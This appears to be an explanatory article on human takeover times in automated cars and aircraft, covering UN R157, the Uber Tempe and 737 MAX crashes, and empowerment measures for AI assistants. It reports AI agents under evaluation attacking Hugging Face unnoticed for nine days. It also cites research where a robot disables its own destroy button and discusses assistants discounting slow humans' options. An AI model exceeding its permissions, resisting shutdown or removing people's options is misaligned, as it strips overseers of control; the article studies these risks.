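time required = max(time to get ready, time to understand) + time to complete the manoeuvre

"Time to understand" means the time until the driver knows enough to choose that particular action. A driver can turn the wheel before then, so the takeover time may be shorter than the time to understand.

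The driver with the magazine has six seconds before reaching the lorry. Suppose their hands are on the wheel after 2.2 seconds, they are sure the next lane is free after four seconds, and changing lanes takes three. If they steer as soon as their hands are ready, they finish after 5.2 seconds, so a calculation based on the first input would count the lane change as a usable option. But they would be moving into a lane they had not checked, as most of the drivers who crashed in Zeeb and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Checking the lane first would bring the total to seven seconds, which is too long.

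A driver may be able to brake before understanding the situation well enough to change lanes, because braking only requires seeing that something is in the way.

Researchers can also estimate the buffer drivers need from how often they crash. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds after the takeover. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that met the researchers' target for collisions. Added to a takeover time of 2.7 seconds, this gives 6.7 seconds, slightly more than the driver with the magazine has. The right buffer for a stopped lorry may be different, but adding one of about this size comes much closer to the time required than the takeover time alone.

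Steering takes 35 to 40 seconds to settle, and whether that time should count also depends on what the driver has to do. It matters a great deal if the car hands back control just before a narrow lane through roadworks, where the driver has to hold a steady course immediately, but hardly at all if the driver only has to stop.

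## How much time do rules and designers allow, and when was it too little?

Takeover times vary between drivers, but rule writers and designers must decide how long a machine will wait for a person. A United Nations regulation requires Level 3 cars to wait at least ten seconds for the driver before they begin stopping on their own. Uber's test cars and Boeing's 737 MAX relied on operators and pilots to act much faster, and people died when the operators and pilots did not act in time.

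### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that can stay in their lane and control their speed for long periods without driver input. These cars may drive themselves only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version came into force in January 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, and limited the cars to 60 km/h. The limit has been 130 km/h since 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when it has to stop without the driver's help.

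The regulation's name for a takeover request is a "transition demand". The car must issue one as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fault of its own. If it knows about the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. The request then leads to the following steps:

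1. The car immediately shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Its built-in screens stop showing whatever the driver was watching. The car keeps driving, though it may slow down.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes vibration.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, if the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², to stop in the safest place it can reach.
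4. Once the car is stationary, the system switches off. The car does not move again until someone drives it.

Switching off the car's screens helps only drivers who were using them, not those holding a phone or a magazine, and handheld objects delay drivers more than the car's screens do.

The driver can still take over while the car is braking. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds, so with the ten seconds before braking starts, the driver has at least 19 seconds before the car stops. If the car holds its speed for those ten seconds, it travels 361 metres before braking and another 163 metres while braking. At that speed, a request to take over for a motorway exit therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. In a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin to stop at once instead of waiting ten seconds.

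### When a collision is less than ten seconds away

If a collision is less than ten seconds away, the driver cannot have ten seconds to respond, so the regulation requires the car itself to avoid it. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it drives itself. If a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent it, the car must also carry out an emergency manoeuvre, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over. It may brake as hard as it can, or cross into another lane if that is at least as safe.

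In the lorry example, a car travelling at 30 m/s could stop within 180 metres by braking at only 2.5 m/s². If it did not slow down, a collision would become imminent three seconds after the chime, when the car was 90 metres from the lorry. The driver who needed four seconds would still be reaching for the controls at that point, but a car that met the regulation would stop by itself.

The regulation also sets out when the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. If the closing speed is v metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is greater than:

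v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the time needed to brake at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds is for starting to brake. The other vehicle must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, so the car has just over a second in total to respond. That is slightly less than the 1.25 seconds Green gives for an attentive driver to respond to unexpected brake lights. The person inside the car, who may be reading, has at least ten seconds to take over.

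In an emergency, the car may also delay switching off its automation until the danger has passed, and it may weaken or block a steering or pedal input that would cause a collision. This could have helped the drivers in Zeeb and colleagues' experiment who steered into an occupied lane. But the driver briefly loses some control of the car, which could be harmful if the car's assessment of the situation is wrong.

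### How ten seconds compares with measured takeover times

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. If takeover times for people reading a magazine follow the lognormal distribution assumed earlier, about one in eight people will not have responded when the warning gets stronger after four seconds, but only about one in 2,000 will take longer than ten. People holding a phone when nothing is urgent take 4.3 seconds on average, and about one in 60 will take longer than ten seconds if the standard deviation is two seconds.

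If a driver does not take over within the ten seconds, the car begins to brake and the driver can still take over, so being slow does not by itself cause a crash. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds, by which time such a car would probably have stopped. A stationary car on a motorway endangers other traffic, so the ability to move to the hard shoulder matters more at higher speeds.

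The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. It monitors signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, and the car takes the full 30 seconds to detect it, warns for 15 seconds, then waits ten seconds after the takeover request. The car will travel about two kilometres before it starts to stop.

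Carmakers can be stricter. Capital One's *2023 Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot Review and Test Drive* describes a Level 3 car that chimed if the driver closed their eyes for more than a few seconds. The driver had ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, while the warnings escalated from messages, lights and chimes to a jerk of the seatbelt.

Drivers can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is also enough, but only if the car detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a better test than checking only for hands on the wheel. The car may then withdraw its steering support gradually, which is sensible because drivers can take 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily.

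### Where Level 3 stands in late 2026

The two best-known Level 3 systems are no longer offered in new cars. BMW offered its Personal Pilot from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. It worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that it did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. It cost €5,110, while the Level 2 system in BMW's new iX3 costs €1,450. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make a profit. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW was still developing the technology in November.

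Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed there from 60 to 95 km/h. In the United States, it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American drivers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year to use it. Mercedes left the system out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026. Jörg Burzer, the company's technical chief, conceded that the system had come too early and offered customers too little, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has not given a date.

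Other companies are still interested. According to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE in February 2026, Ford plans to offer an eyes-off system on affordable electric cars from 2028, and General Motors and Honda have also announced plans for Level 3. China cleared a car with Level 3 capability for the first time in December 2025. But Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025, which S&P Global (2026) attributes to high cost, complex validation and limited consumer interest.

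These companies cite demand, cost and the narrow conditions in which the systems worked, and none gives the handoff as its main reason for withdrawing. Outside observers put more weight on the handoff. Some executives and experts told Reuters that passing control back and forth is unworkable or unsafe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said that a car has to detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over, a process he said would take "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* lists the "handover problem" alongside cost, liability and demand.

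These reasons are hard to separate, because a safe handoff is expensive. A car that has to keep driving after a fault needs spare equipment. Auto.cz reports that Drive Pilot had backups for steering, brakes, power and some of its sensors. It also reports that Post did not think every customer would pay for the extra sensors and safety architecture that Level 3 requires. Reuters cites a McKinsey survey that estimates a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. If drivers could take over instantly, carmakers could probably leave out much of this equipment.

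Both companies now favour Level 2, which is cheaper and works in more places but does not guarantee the driver ten seconds to take over. BMW's motorway assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, so it depends on them staying attentive through long periods when they have nothing to do.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars also depended on an attentive person. On the night of 18 March 2018, one was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if it made a mistake. It killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road.

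The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The times below come from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detected Herzberg. It then kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. |
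| 1.5 s | The system classified her as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer round her. |
| 1.2 s | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but its design delayed any response by one second. |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up at the road. |
| 0.2 s | The system began to slow the car and sounded an alert. |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer, which switched the system off. |

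Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive attributes the failure partly to the software's assumption that pedestrians would use crosswalks.

Uber had added the one-second delay because of false alarms, to give the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the alert sounded at the end of that second, so the operator had no signal during it. She then had 0.2 seconds, in which the car travelled about four metres. People take longer than that to press a button in response to a light they are expecting, so the alert could not have helped anyone.

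The operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, which is normal for an attentive driver faced with a surprise. The delay came earlier, while she was looking towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

An operator who was watching the road could probably have stopped in time. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, or 19 m/s. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², it would have needed about 60 metres to stop. The car covered the last 60 metres in just over three seconds, and the system had detected Herzberg more than two seconds before that. She may have been harder for a person to see in the dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact.

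The car could also have slowed itself down. If it had braked at 6 m/s² when it determined that a collision was imminent, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 35 km/h instead of 63 km/h. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Uber had disabled its system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. Volvo's own emergency braking was also off while Uber's system was driving. Uber had good reason to worry about needless emergency stops, but it left the operator as the only protection against software mistakes.

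### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Boeing made a similar assumption about professional pilots. It gave the 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down, by moving the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail), if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings repeatedly triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

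The pilots could counter each movement of the stabiliser with a switch on the control column, then turn off its motor with two cut-out switches between the seats. Boeing expected them to recognise the problem and respond quickly. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reports an assumed response time of four seconds. It also describes an internal Boeing document which recorded that a response slower than ten seconds was catastrophic in a simulator.

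At low speed, the software could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. A pilot who responded after four seconds would limit the movement to about 1.1 degrees, but one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5. If the pilot countered the movement without using the cut-out switches, the software could start again five seconds later.

Ethiopia's accident investigators published a timeline of the second crash in their preliminary report of April 2019. The first half-minute went as follows:

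| Time after the first activation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software began pushing the nose down and continued for nine seconds. |
| 12 s | The pilots moved the stabiliser back slightly. |
| 20 s | The software pushed the nose down again. |
| 28 s | The pilots countered it for longer. |
| 35 s | The first officer called for the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed. |

The crew identified the correct action, but only after 35 seconds, when the stabiliser was far out of position. They could not move it back with the hand wheel, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. They then seem to have turned the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed less than four minutes after the first activation.

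The pilots also faced other warnings. The faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. It started just after take-off, more than a minute before the software first acted. The captain's and first officer's instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. Each warning suggested a different problem, and the pilots had to work out which to deal with first.

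The NTSB examined Boeing's assumption in 2019, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that might cause this, so the test pilots did not get the other warnings that fault would have triggered. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure could produce. Nuclear regulators already expect designers to show that operators can act in time before relying on them to do so.

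Quick reactions alone were not enough to prevent the Lion Air crash. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain countered the software's nose-down commands more than 20 times in about six minutes, but the crew never used the cut-out switches. He responded to each command soon enough to keep flying, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. Boeing's figure of four seconds might be reasonable for noticing that the nose is dropping, but working out why it keeps dropping takes longer.

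### When nobody notices for days

People who oversee software may also have a way to stop it but not know that they need to. Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for noticing a problem or stopping the system.

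This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates how long noticing can take. Software agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Fortune's reporting give these dates:

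- **11 to 13 July:** The attack took place.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. It acted once it knew, so the delay was in noticing. If stopping the agents would have taken one minute, a stop button that worked in one second would have saved 59 seconds out of nine days. An alarm on the first day might have prevented most of the attack.

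A person watching the agents might not have noticed sooner. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at ten seconds each would take over 190 hours. To oversee agents effectively at this scale, people would need a way to pick out the few messages that matter.

### Did the person fail, or did the design?

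People usually explain accidents like these by saying either that the person failed to do their job or that the designers expected a response few people could make.

There is a strong case that the operator in Tempe failed at her job, which was to watch the road. Had she looked up a few seconds earlier, she would probably have had time to stop without unusual skill or speed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her.

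But the NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Fortune reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. People pay less attention to a machine that rarely makes mistakes. Dixit and colleagues found that other companies' test drivers took over more slowly as their cars covered more miles, so Uber could have foreseen that some operators would look away.

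The case against the pilots is weaker, because they were attentive and trying to save their aircraft, but some evidence supports it. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft met the same fault, used the cut-out switches and landed safely, though they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power, and the resulting speed made the stabiliser harder to move. In comments on the Ethiopian investigators' draft final report, the NTSB agreed that the software had contributed to the crash, but argued that the crew could still have recovered by following existing procedures.

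So recovery was possible, but Boeing could not necessarily count on it. Only one of the three crews who met this fault in flight recovered. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, but they cast serious doubt on a design that needed nearly every crew to respond correctly within seconds.

An investigator can conclude both that a person should have acted differently and that the designer should have expected some people not to. If the main problem is the person, the obvious remedies are training, supervision and punishment, whereas for a design problem they are earlier alerts, more time or a machine that can handle the situation without a human response.

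The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, leans towards the design explanation for automated cars. In June 2026, the United Nations adopted broader rules for automated driving. These require a system to drive at least as well as a competent person, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also warns against underestimating how demanding it is for people to supervise such a system.

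Uber and Boeing both changed their software after the accidents. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each event, and limits the push so that pilots can overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also received new training, but with the revised software they no longer had to find the cut-out switches within seconds to keep control.

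## How can an option be discounted by the chance of using it in time?

Boeing counted on pilots to stop the 737 MAX's faulty software, but only one of the three crews who met the fault in flight recovered. The cut-out switches were worth something to those crews, though less than a control that every crew would have used in time. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply an option's value by a weight:

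weight = probability that time required ≤ time available

The weight is the chance that the person can complete the action in time, from 0 if they never can to 1 if they always can. If cancelling a wrong payment would save a user £100, and they have a 30% chance of noticing and cancelling it in time, the cancel button is worth £30 to them on average. A missing response counts as taking infinite time, so it also lowers the weight.

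### What nuclear engineers count on

Nuclear engineers have to decide which emergency actions they can leave to people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified this as a safety issue in 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, existing plants relied on operators to respond to some disturbances. In some reactors, after a coolant pipe broke, operators had to manually switch the emergency cooling from injecting new water to recirculating water already in the plant. The time they had depended on the size of the break.

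Under the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), a safety analysis may take credit for an operator's action only if the action meets certain time requirements. Taking credit means relying on the action to show that the plant is safe. If operators would have too little time, an automatic system has to act instead. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 edition's timing rules as simple rules for preliminary design, with conservative margins.

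An action gets either full credit or none, so one that narrowly misses the requirement gets none even if most operators would complete it in time. This rule makes sense for a plant that has to be safe with nearly every crew, but it is little help in estimating how much an option is worth to a particular person.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task, can give partial credit. It treats the time required and the time available as uncertain and compares their distributions. If F(t) is the probability that the person needs at most t seconds, f(t) is the probability density of the time available, and the two times are independent, then:

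weight = ∫ F(t) f(t) dt

An option's weight is the chance of being quick enough to use it, averaged over the possible times available. The probability of being too late is 1 minus this weight.

To use this formula, engineers need a distribution for the time required. *Safety-related operator actions*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposes a computer model of operators that produces a distribution of times to complete an action correctly, so a quick mistake does not count. For the driver of an automated car, the equivalent would be the time to complete a safe lane change, including checking that the lane is free.

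The distribution can also go out of date. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking time requirements. The NRC reviews the human factors of plant modifications that could affect safety by changing operators' tasks, for example by replacing an automatic action with a manual one.

### A reading driver's chance of changing lanes

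Li and colleagues (2018) found that younger drivers who had been reading needed an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. A lognormal distribution with this mean and standard deviation puts about 44% of takeovers within three seconds, 82% within five and 95% within seven. The lognormal fit is an illustration and does not come from their study.

Suppose the driver has to change lanes, which takes two seconds once they have taken over. The takeover must then be complete two seconds before the time budget runs out:

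| Time budget | Time left for taking over | Weight of the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3 s | 44% |
| 6 s | 4 s | 67% |
| 7 s | 5 s | 82% |
| 8 s | 6 s | 91% |
| 9 s | 7 s | 95% |

With a budget of seven seconds, the weight is 82%, so we expect 18% of drivers to be too late. Comparing only the takeover time with the budget, without allowing time for the manoeuvre, would give a weight of 95%.

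Uncertainty about the budget lowers the weight further. If the driver is equally likely to have five seconds or nine, the weight is the average of 44% and 95%, or about 69%. The average budget is still seven seconds, but losing two seconds lowers the weight more than gaining two raises it.

The 82% weight may be too low for a real emergency, because the handoffs in the experiment were not urgent, which lengthened the takeover times, and drivers who could see a lorry ahead would probably hurry. But it could also be too high, since a driver who has taken over may still need to check whether the next lane is free. If another 5% of drivers never responded, the weight would fall to 78%.

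### Measuring influence in bits

The weight applies to one option at a time. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, covers all of a person's possible actions at once. It treats the world as a communication channel. The person's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E(s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

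Here s is the present state, A is the person's sequence of actions and S′ is the later state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after. The maximum is over all the probabilities the person could give to each possible sequence of actions, so empowerment measures what they could do, regardless of what they choose.

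*Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control* (Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, 2013) gives the example of a pop-up window with OK and Cancel buttons. If both buttons always work, the user has 1 bit of empowerment. If Cancel has the same effect as OK one time in ten, the user has about 0.76 bits. If both buttons produce either result at random, the user has no empowerment, despite having two buttons to press.

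By the same formula, a deadline can act like a faulty button. Suppose a payment goes through unless the user cancels it within ten seconds, and a user who wants to cancel is too late one time in ten. Their empowerment is again 0.76 bits. With an 82% chance of cancelling in time, it is 0.64 bits, and with a 50% chance it is only 0.32. Empowerment falls faster than the chance of cancelling in time because a payment that went through may mean either that the user approved it or that they were too late.

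### Why the usual definition can miss a reaction delay

The payment example has a delay only because the late response is built into what the button does. The usual definition of empowerment doesn't account for the time a person needs to react. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the action sequences in this definition are open-loop, which means that the person can't change their actions in response to what happens along the way.

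Suppose a person can take one of four actions every half-second, and every sequence of actions leads to a different result. Each choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In three seconds they make six choices, so their empowerment is 12 bits.

Now suppose that something unexpected happens at the start, and the person needs two seconds to respond. Their first four actions can't depend on the event, so only the last two, worth 4 bits, can be a response to it. For delays of up to three seconds, the general rule in this example is:

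bits available for a response = 2 × (3 − delay) / 0.5

With a delay of three seconds, there are none left.

The other bits may remain. A driver who is already moving over for a motorway exit will keep doing so for a second or two after a lorry comes into view, and this still changes where the car ends up. So a delay stops drivers from responding to new events, but they can still carry out plans already under way. The full 12 bits are a fair measure of a driver's influence over which exit they take, but far too high for their influence over whether they avoid the lorry. A driver reading a magazine has no steering plan under way, so they have neither kind of influence until they take over.

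This calculation needs the whole response model, not just the average delay. If the delay is equally likely to be one second or five, the person has 8 bits for a response half of the time and none the other half, or 4 on average. Using the average delay of three seconds would instead give no bits.

### Noise and delay in one measure

Trendafilov and Murray-Smith extended empowerment to a person who sees a machine's state after a delay. Their model estimates the machine's current state from the last state the person saw and the actions taken since, then calculates how much difference the next action can make.

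Trendafilov and Murray-Smith tested the measure on 12 people who steered a small car along a randomly moving road on a mobile phone. Touching the left, middle or right of a control area moved the car by −5, 0 or 5 pixels, 33 times a second. Each person steered for two minutes in each of three conditions. They report empowerment in nats, converted to bits in the table (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

| Condition | Disturbance | Empowerment |
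|---|---|---|
| High | None | 1.58 bits (1.0986 nats) |
| Medium | Random movement, typically 5 pixels per step | 0.49 bits (0.3391 nats) |
| Low | The same random movement, plus a delay of 10 steps (0.3 seconds) | 0.06 bits (0.0445 nats) |

The delay lowers empowerment because random movements add up before the person can see them. With no delay, a 5-pixel action is about the same size as one step's random movement. With a delay of ten steps, the random movements of about 11 steps typically add up to √11 × 5 ≈ 17 pixels, more than three times the size of the action. Without random movement, the person could work out the car's position exactly from their own actions, so by the same formula a known delay of any length would not lower empowerment. This agrees with the optimal control model of manual steering, in which an operator can predict the effects of their own movements but not a gust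 of wind.

People spent significantly less time off the road in the high condition than in the other two. Performance did not differ significantly between the medium and low conditions, although empowerment was nearly eight times lower in the low condition. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith suggest that people adapted by relying more on what they already knew. They also point out that empowerment fell less in absolute terms from medium to low than from high to medium.

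Another likely reason is that the measure covers only one step. Holding the control to the left for ten steps, or a third of a second, moves the car 50 pixels, while the random movement over the same time is typically about 16. People can therefore have much more influence over ten steps than over one, and that longer influence probably matters more for staying on the road.

Average time off the road, perceived uncertainty and frustration all rose as empowerment fell. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith think empowerment could help predict such measures before designers run costly user studies. The evidence for this is weak because the study had only three conditions, and three averages fall into a given order one time in six by chance. No condition had a delay without random movement, so the study can't separate the two effects.

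The delay in this study was also in the display. The calculation left out people's own reaction delay, which added to the display delay. Trendafilov (2017), in *An information-theoretic account of human–computer interaction*, extends models of human control to include such lags, and stresses that accurate models are hard to obtain.

### Assistants that assume a prompt person

Du and colleagues used empowerment to train assistants that help people without guessing what they want. The assistant receives a reward for doing its task, plus a bonus for the person's empowerment:

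reward = task reward + c × the person's empowerment

The constant c sets how much the bonus matters. In a simple grid world, four blocks that only the assistant could move boxed in a simulated person. Assistants that tried to infer the person's goal always succeeded when they considered only two goals, including the right one. Their success rate fell to 55% when neither goal was right, and to 50% when they considered every space on the grid. The assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded, though the person took more steps to reach the goal.

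Du and colleagues also tested the idea on a video game in which a player has to land a spacecraft with three thrusters. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so they instead simulated ten runs of random actions from each state and measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied. In both the grid world and the game, the estimates of how much a person could do left out reaction delay, because a new action was always available at the next step.

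One simulated pilot in the game, called "Laggy", had an 85% chance of repeating its last action at each step, so it repeated an action nearly six times on average before making a new choice. It landed successfully 12% of the time alone, 38% with an ordinary assistant and 37% with an assistant trained on the bonus. The bonus improved the results of every other imperfect pilot. For example, a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time went from 9% to 31%. Du and colleagues did not test whether the bonus failed to help the Laggy pilot because it ignored the delay. Another possible explanation is that the ordinary assistant had already learned to deal with the lag.

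The bonus helped real players despite their reaction delays. Twenty people landed 33% of the time with it and 17% without it. Their comments suggest that the assistant made the spacecraft slower and steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters. A slower spacecraft gives a person more time to react, so a measure that ignores delay can still lead an assistant to compensate for it. The assistant also learned from games with real players, so their delays affected the task reward even though the bonus didn't account for them.

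Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, come closer to the probability weight. They define a person's power by how likely the person is to reach each of many possible goals:

power = log₂ (sum over goals of probability^ζ)

They suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. A driver who was certain to succeed at either goal, stopping or changing lanes, would have 1 bit of power. If the chances were 95% for stopping and 82% for changing lanes, the driver would have log₂(0.95² + 0.82²) ≈ 0.66 bits.

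Heitzig and Potham allow for human mistakes when calculating these probabilities. In their model, a person at each step either follows a habit or chooses among the possible actions, usually but not always picking a good one. Both kinds of behaviour depend on the present state of the world, and the model has no separate reaction delay. Someone using the model could add one, for example by including in the state whether the driver has noticed the chime. The measure would then discount late options automatically, but the discount would be only as accurate as the model of the person's delay.

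The follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), also discounts goals that take longer to reach, multiplying their value by a factor such as 0.99 for each step. At ten steps per second, a three-second delay reduces a goal's value to 74%. This discount represents a person's impatience and can't replace a model of the deadline, because a driver who is three seconds late may lose the option altogether. Under the paper's "delay invariance" conditions, which concern a similar discount, a delay that shrinks the chances of all goals by the same factor should not change which situation counts as better. Reaction delays usually don't shrink all chances equally, since they can rule out a lane change but still leave time to brake.

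### How assuming an instant response changes a decision

An assistant that assumes people respond instantly overestimates their options, which can reverse its ranking of two possible actions. If it overestimated everyone's options by the same proportion, the error might not matter much, since the assistant only has to compare its own actions.

Suppose a car can either keep its speed, which leaves four manoeuvres open but gives the driver only three seconds to take over, or slow down at once, which leaves two manoeuvres and seven seconds. If the driver could take over instantly, keeping the speed would look better because it leaves more options. Now weight each option by the chance that the driver takes over in time. With the lognormal fit above, and ignoring the time for the manoeuvre itself, that chance is 44% for each of the four options and 95% for each of the two. The totals are about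 1.7 and 1.9, so slowing down is slightly better. Squaring the probabilities, as Heitzig and Potham do, gives totals of 0.8 and 1.8, which makes slowing down much better.

Assuming that people reply instantly could also lead an assistant to ask too many questions. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, a robot can ask a person to confirm an order before carrying it out, in case the order was a mistake. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and each reply takes one step, asking for one confirmation raises the discounted chance of the right outcome from 0.89 to 0.96. But if every reply, including the original order, takes ten steps, the same formula gives 0.81 without a confirmation and 0.78 with one, though this calculation is not in the paper. A robot that assumed instant replies would ask the slower person to confirm anyway, which would lower the discounted chance of the right outcome.

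Heitzig and Potham warn in their 2025 paper that inaccurate models of the world could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. Estimates of reaction time seem especially prone to this. An assistant scored on how much power people have could raise its score by overestimating how fast they react, without giving them any more power.

### Could discounting an option justify removing it?

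An assistant that knows a person is slow might also err by giving the person's option a weight near zero. It may then have no reason to preserve the option and may take over instead. A slow person would then lose the choices they most needed help to keep.

Heitzig and Potham's results on off switches show that an assistant designed to increase human power might remove a person's options. In one of their examples, a robot can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot could never help again. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless the person is too likely to press either button or the robot's help is worth too much. These results do not depend on reaction time, so what follows about slow people is an inference from the weighting rule.

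A low weight does not by itself make it worthwhile to remove an option. If keeping the option costs nothing, even a small weight is better than none. Whether the option is worth keeping depends on the kind of cost:

- Some costs arise only when the person uses the option, such as the cost of pausing a robot by mistake. A person who can rarely act in time will also rarely cause this cost, so the weight reduces the benefit and the cost together.
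- Other costs arise whether or not the person acts, such as driving slowly in case they want to take over. These stay the same as the weight falls, so at some point the option is no longer worth its cost.

The main reply to the objection is that the weight depends on the time available, which the assistant can often increase. Warning the reading driver seven seconds before the obstacle instead of five raises the weight of a lane change from 44% to 82%. An assistant meant to preserve the driver's options therefore has a reason to warn them earlier. It would have no such reason if it assumed an instant response, because the lane change would have a weight of 100% at either time.

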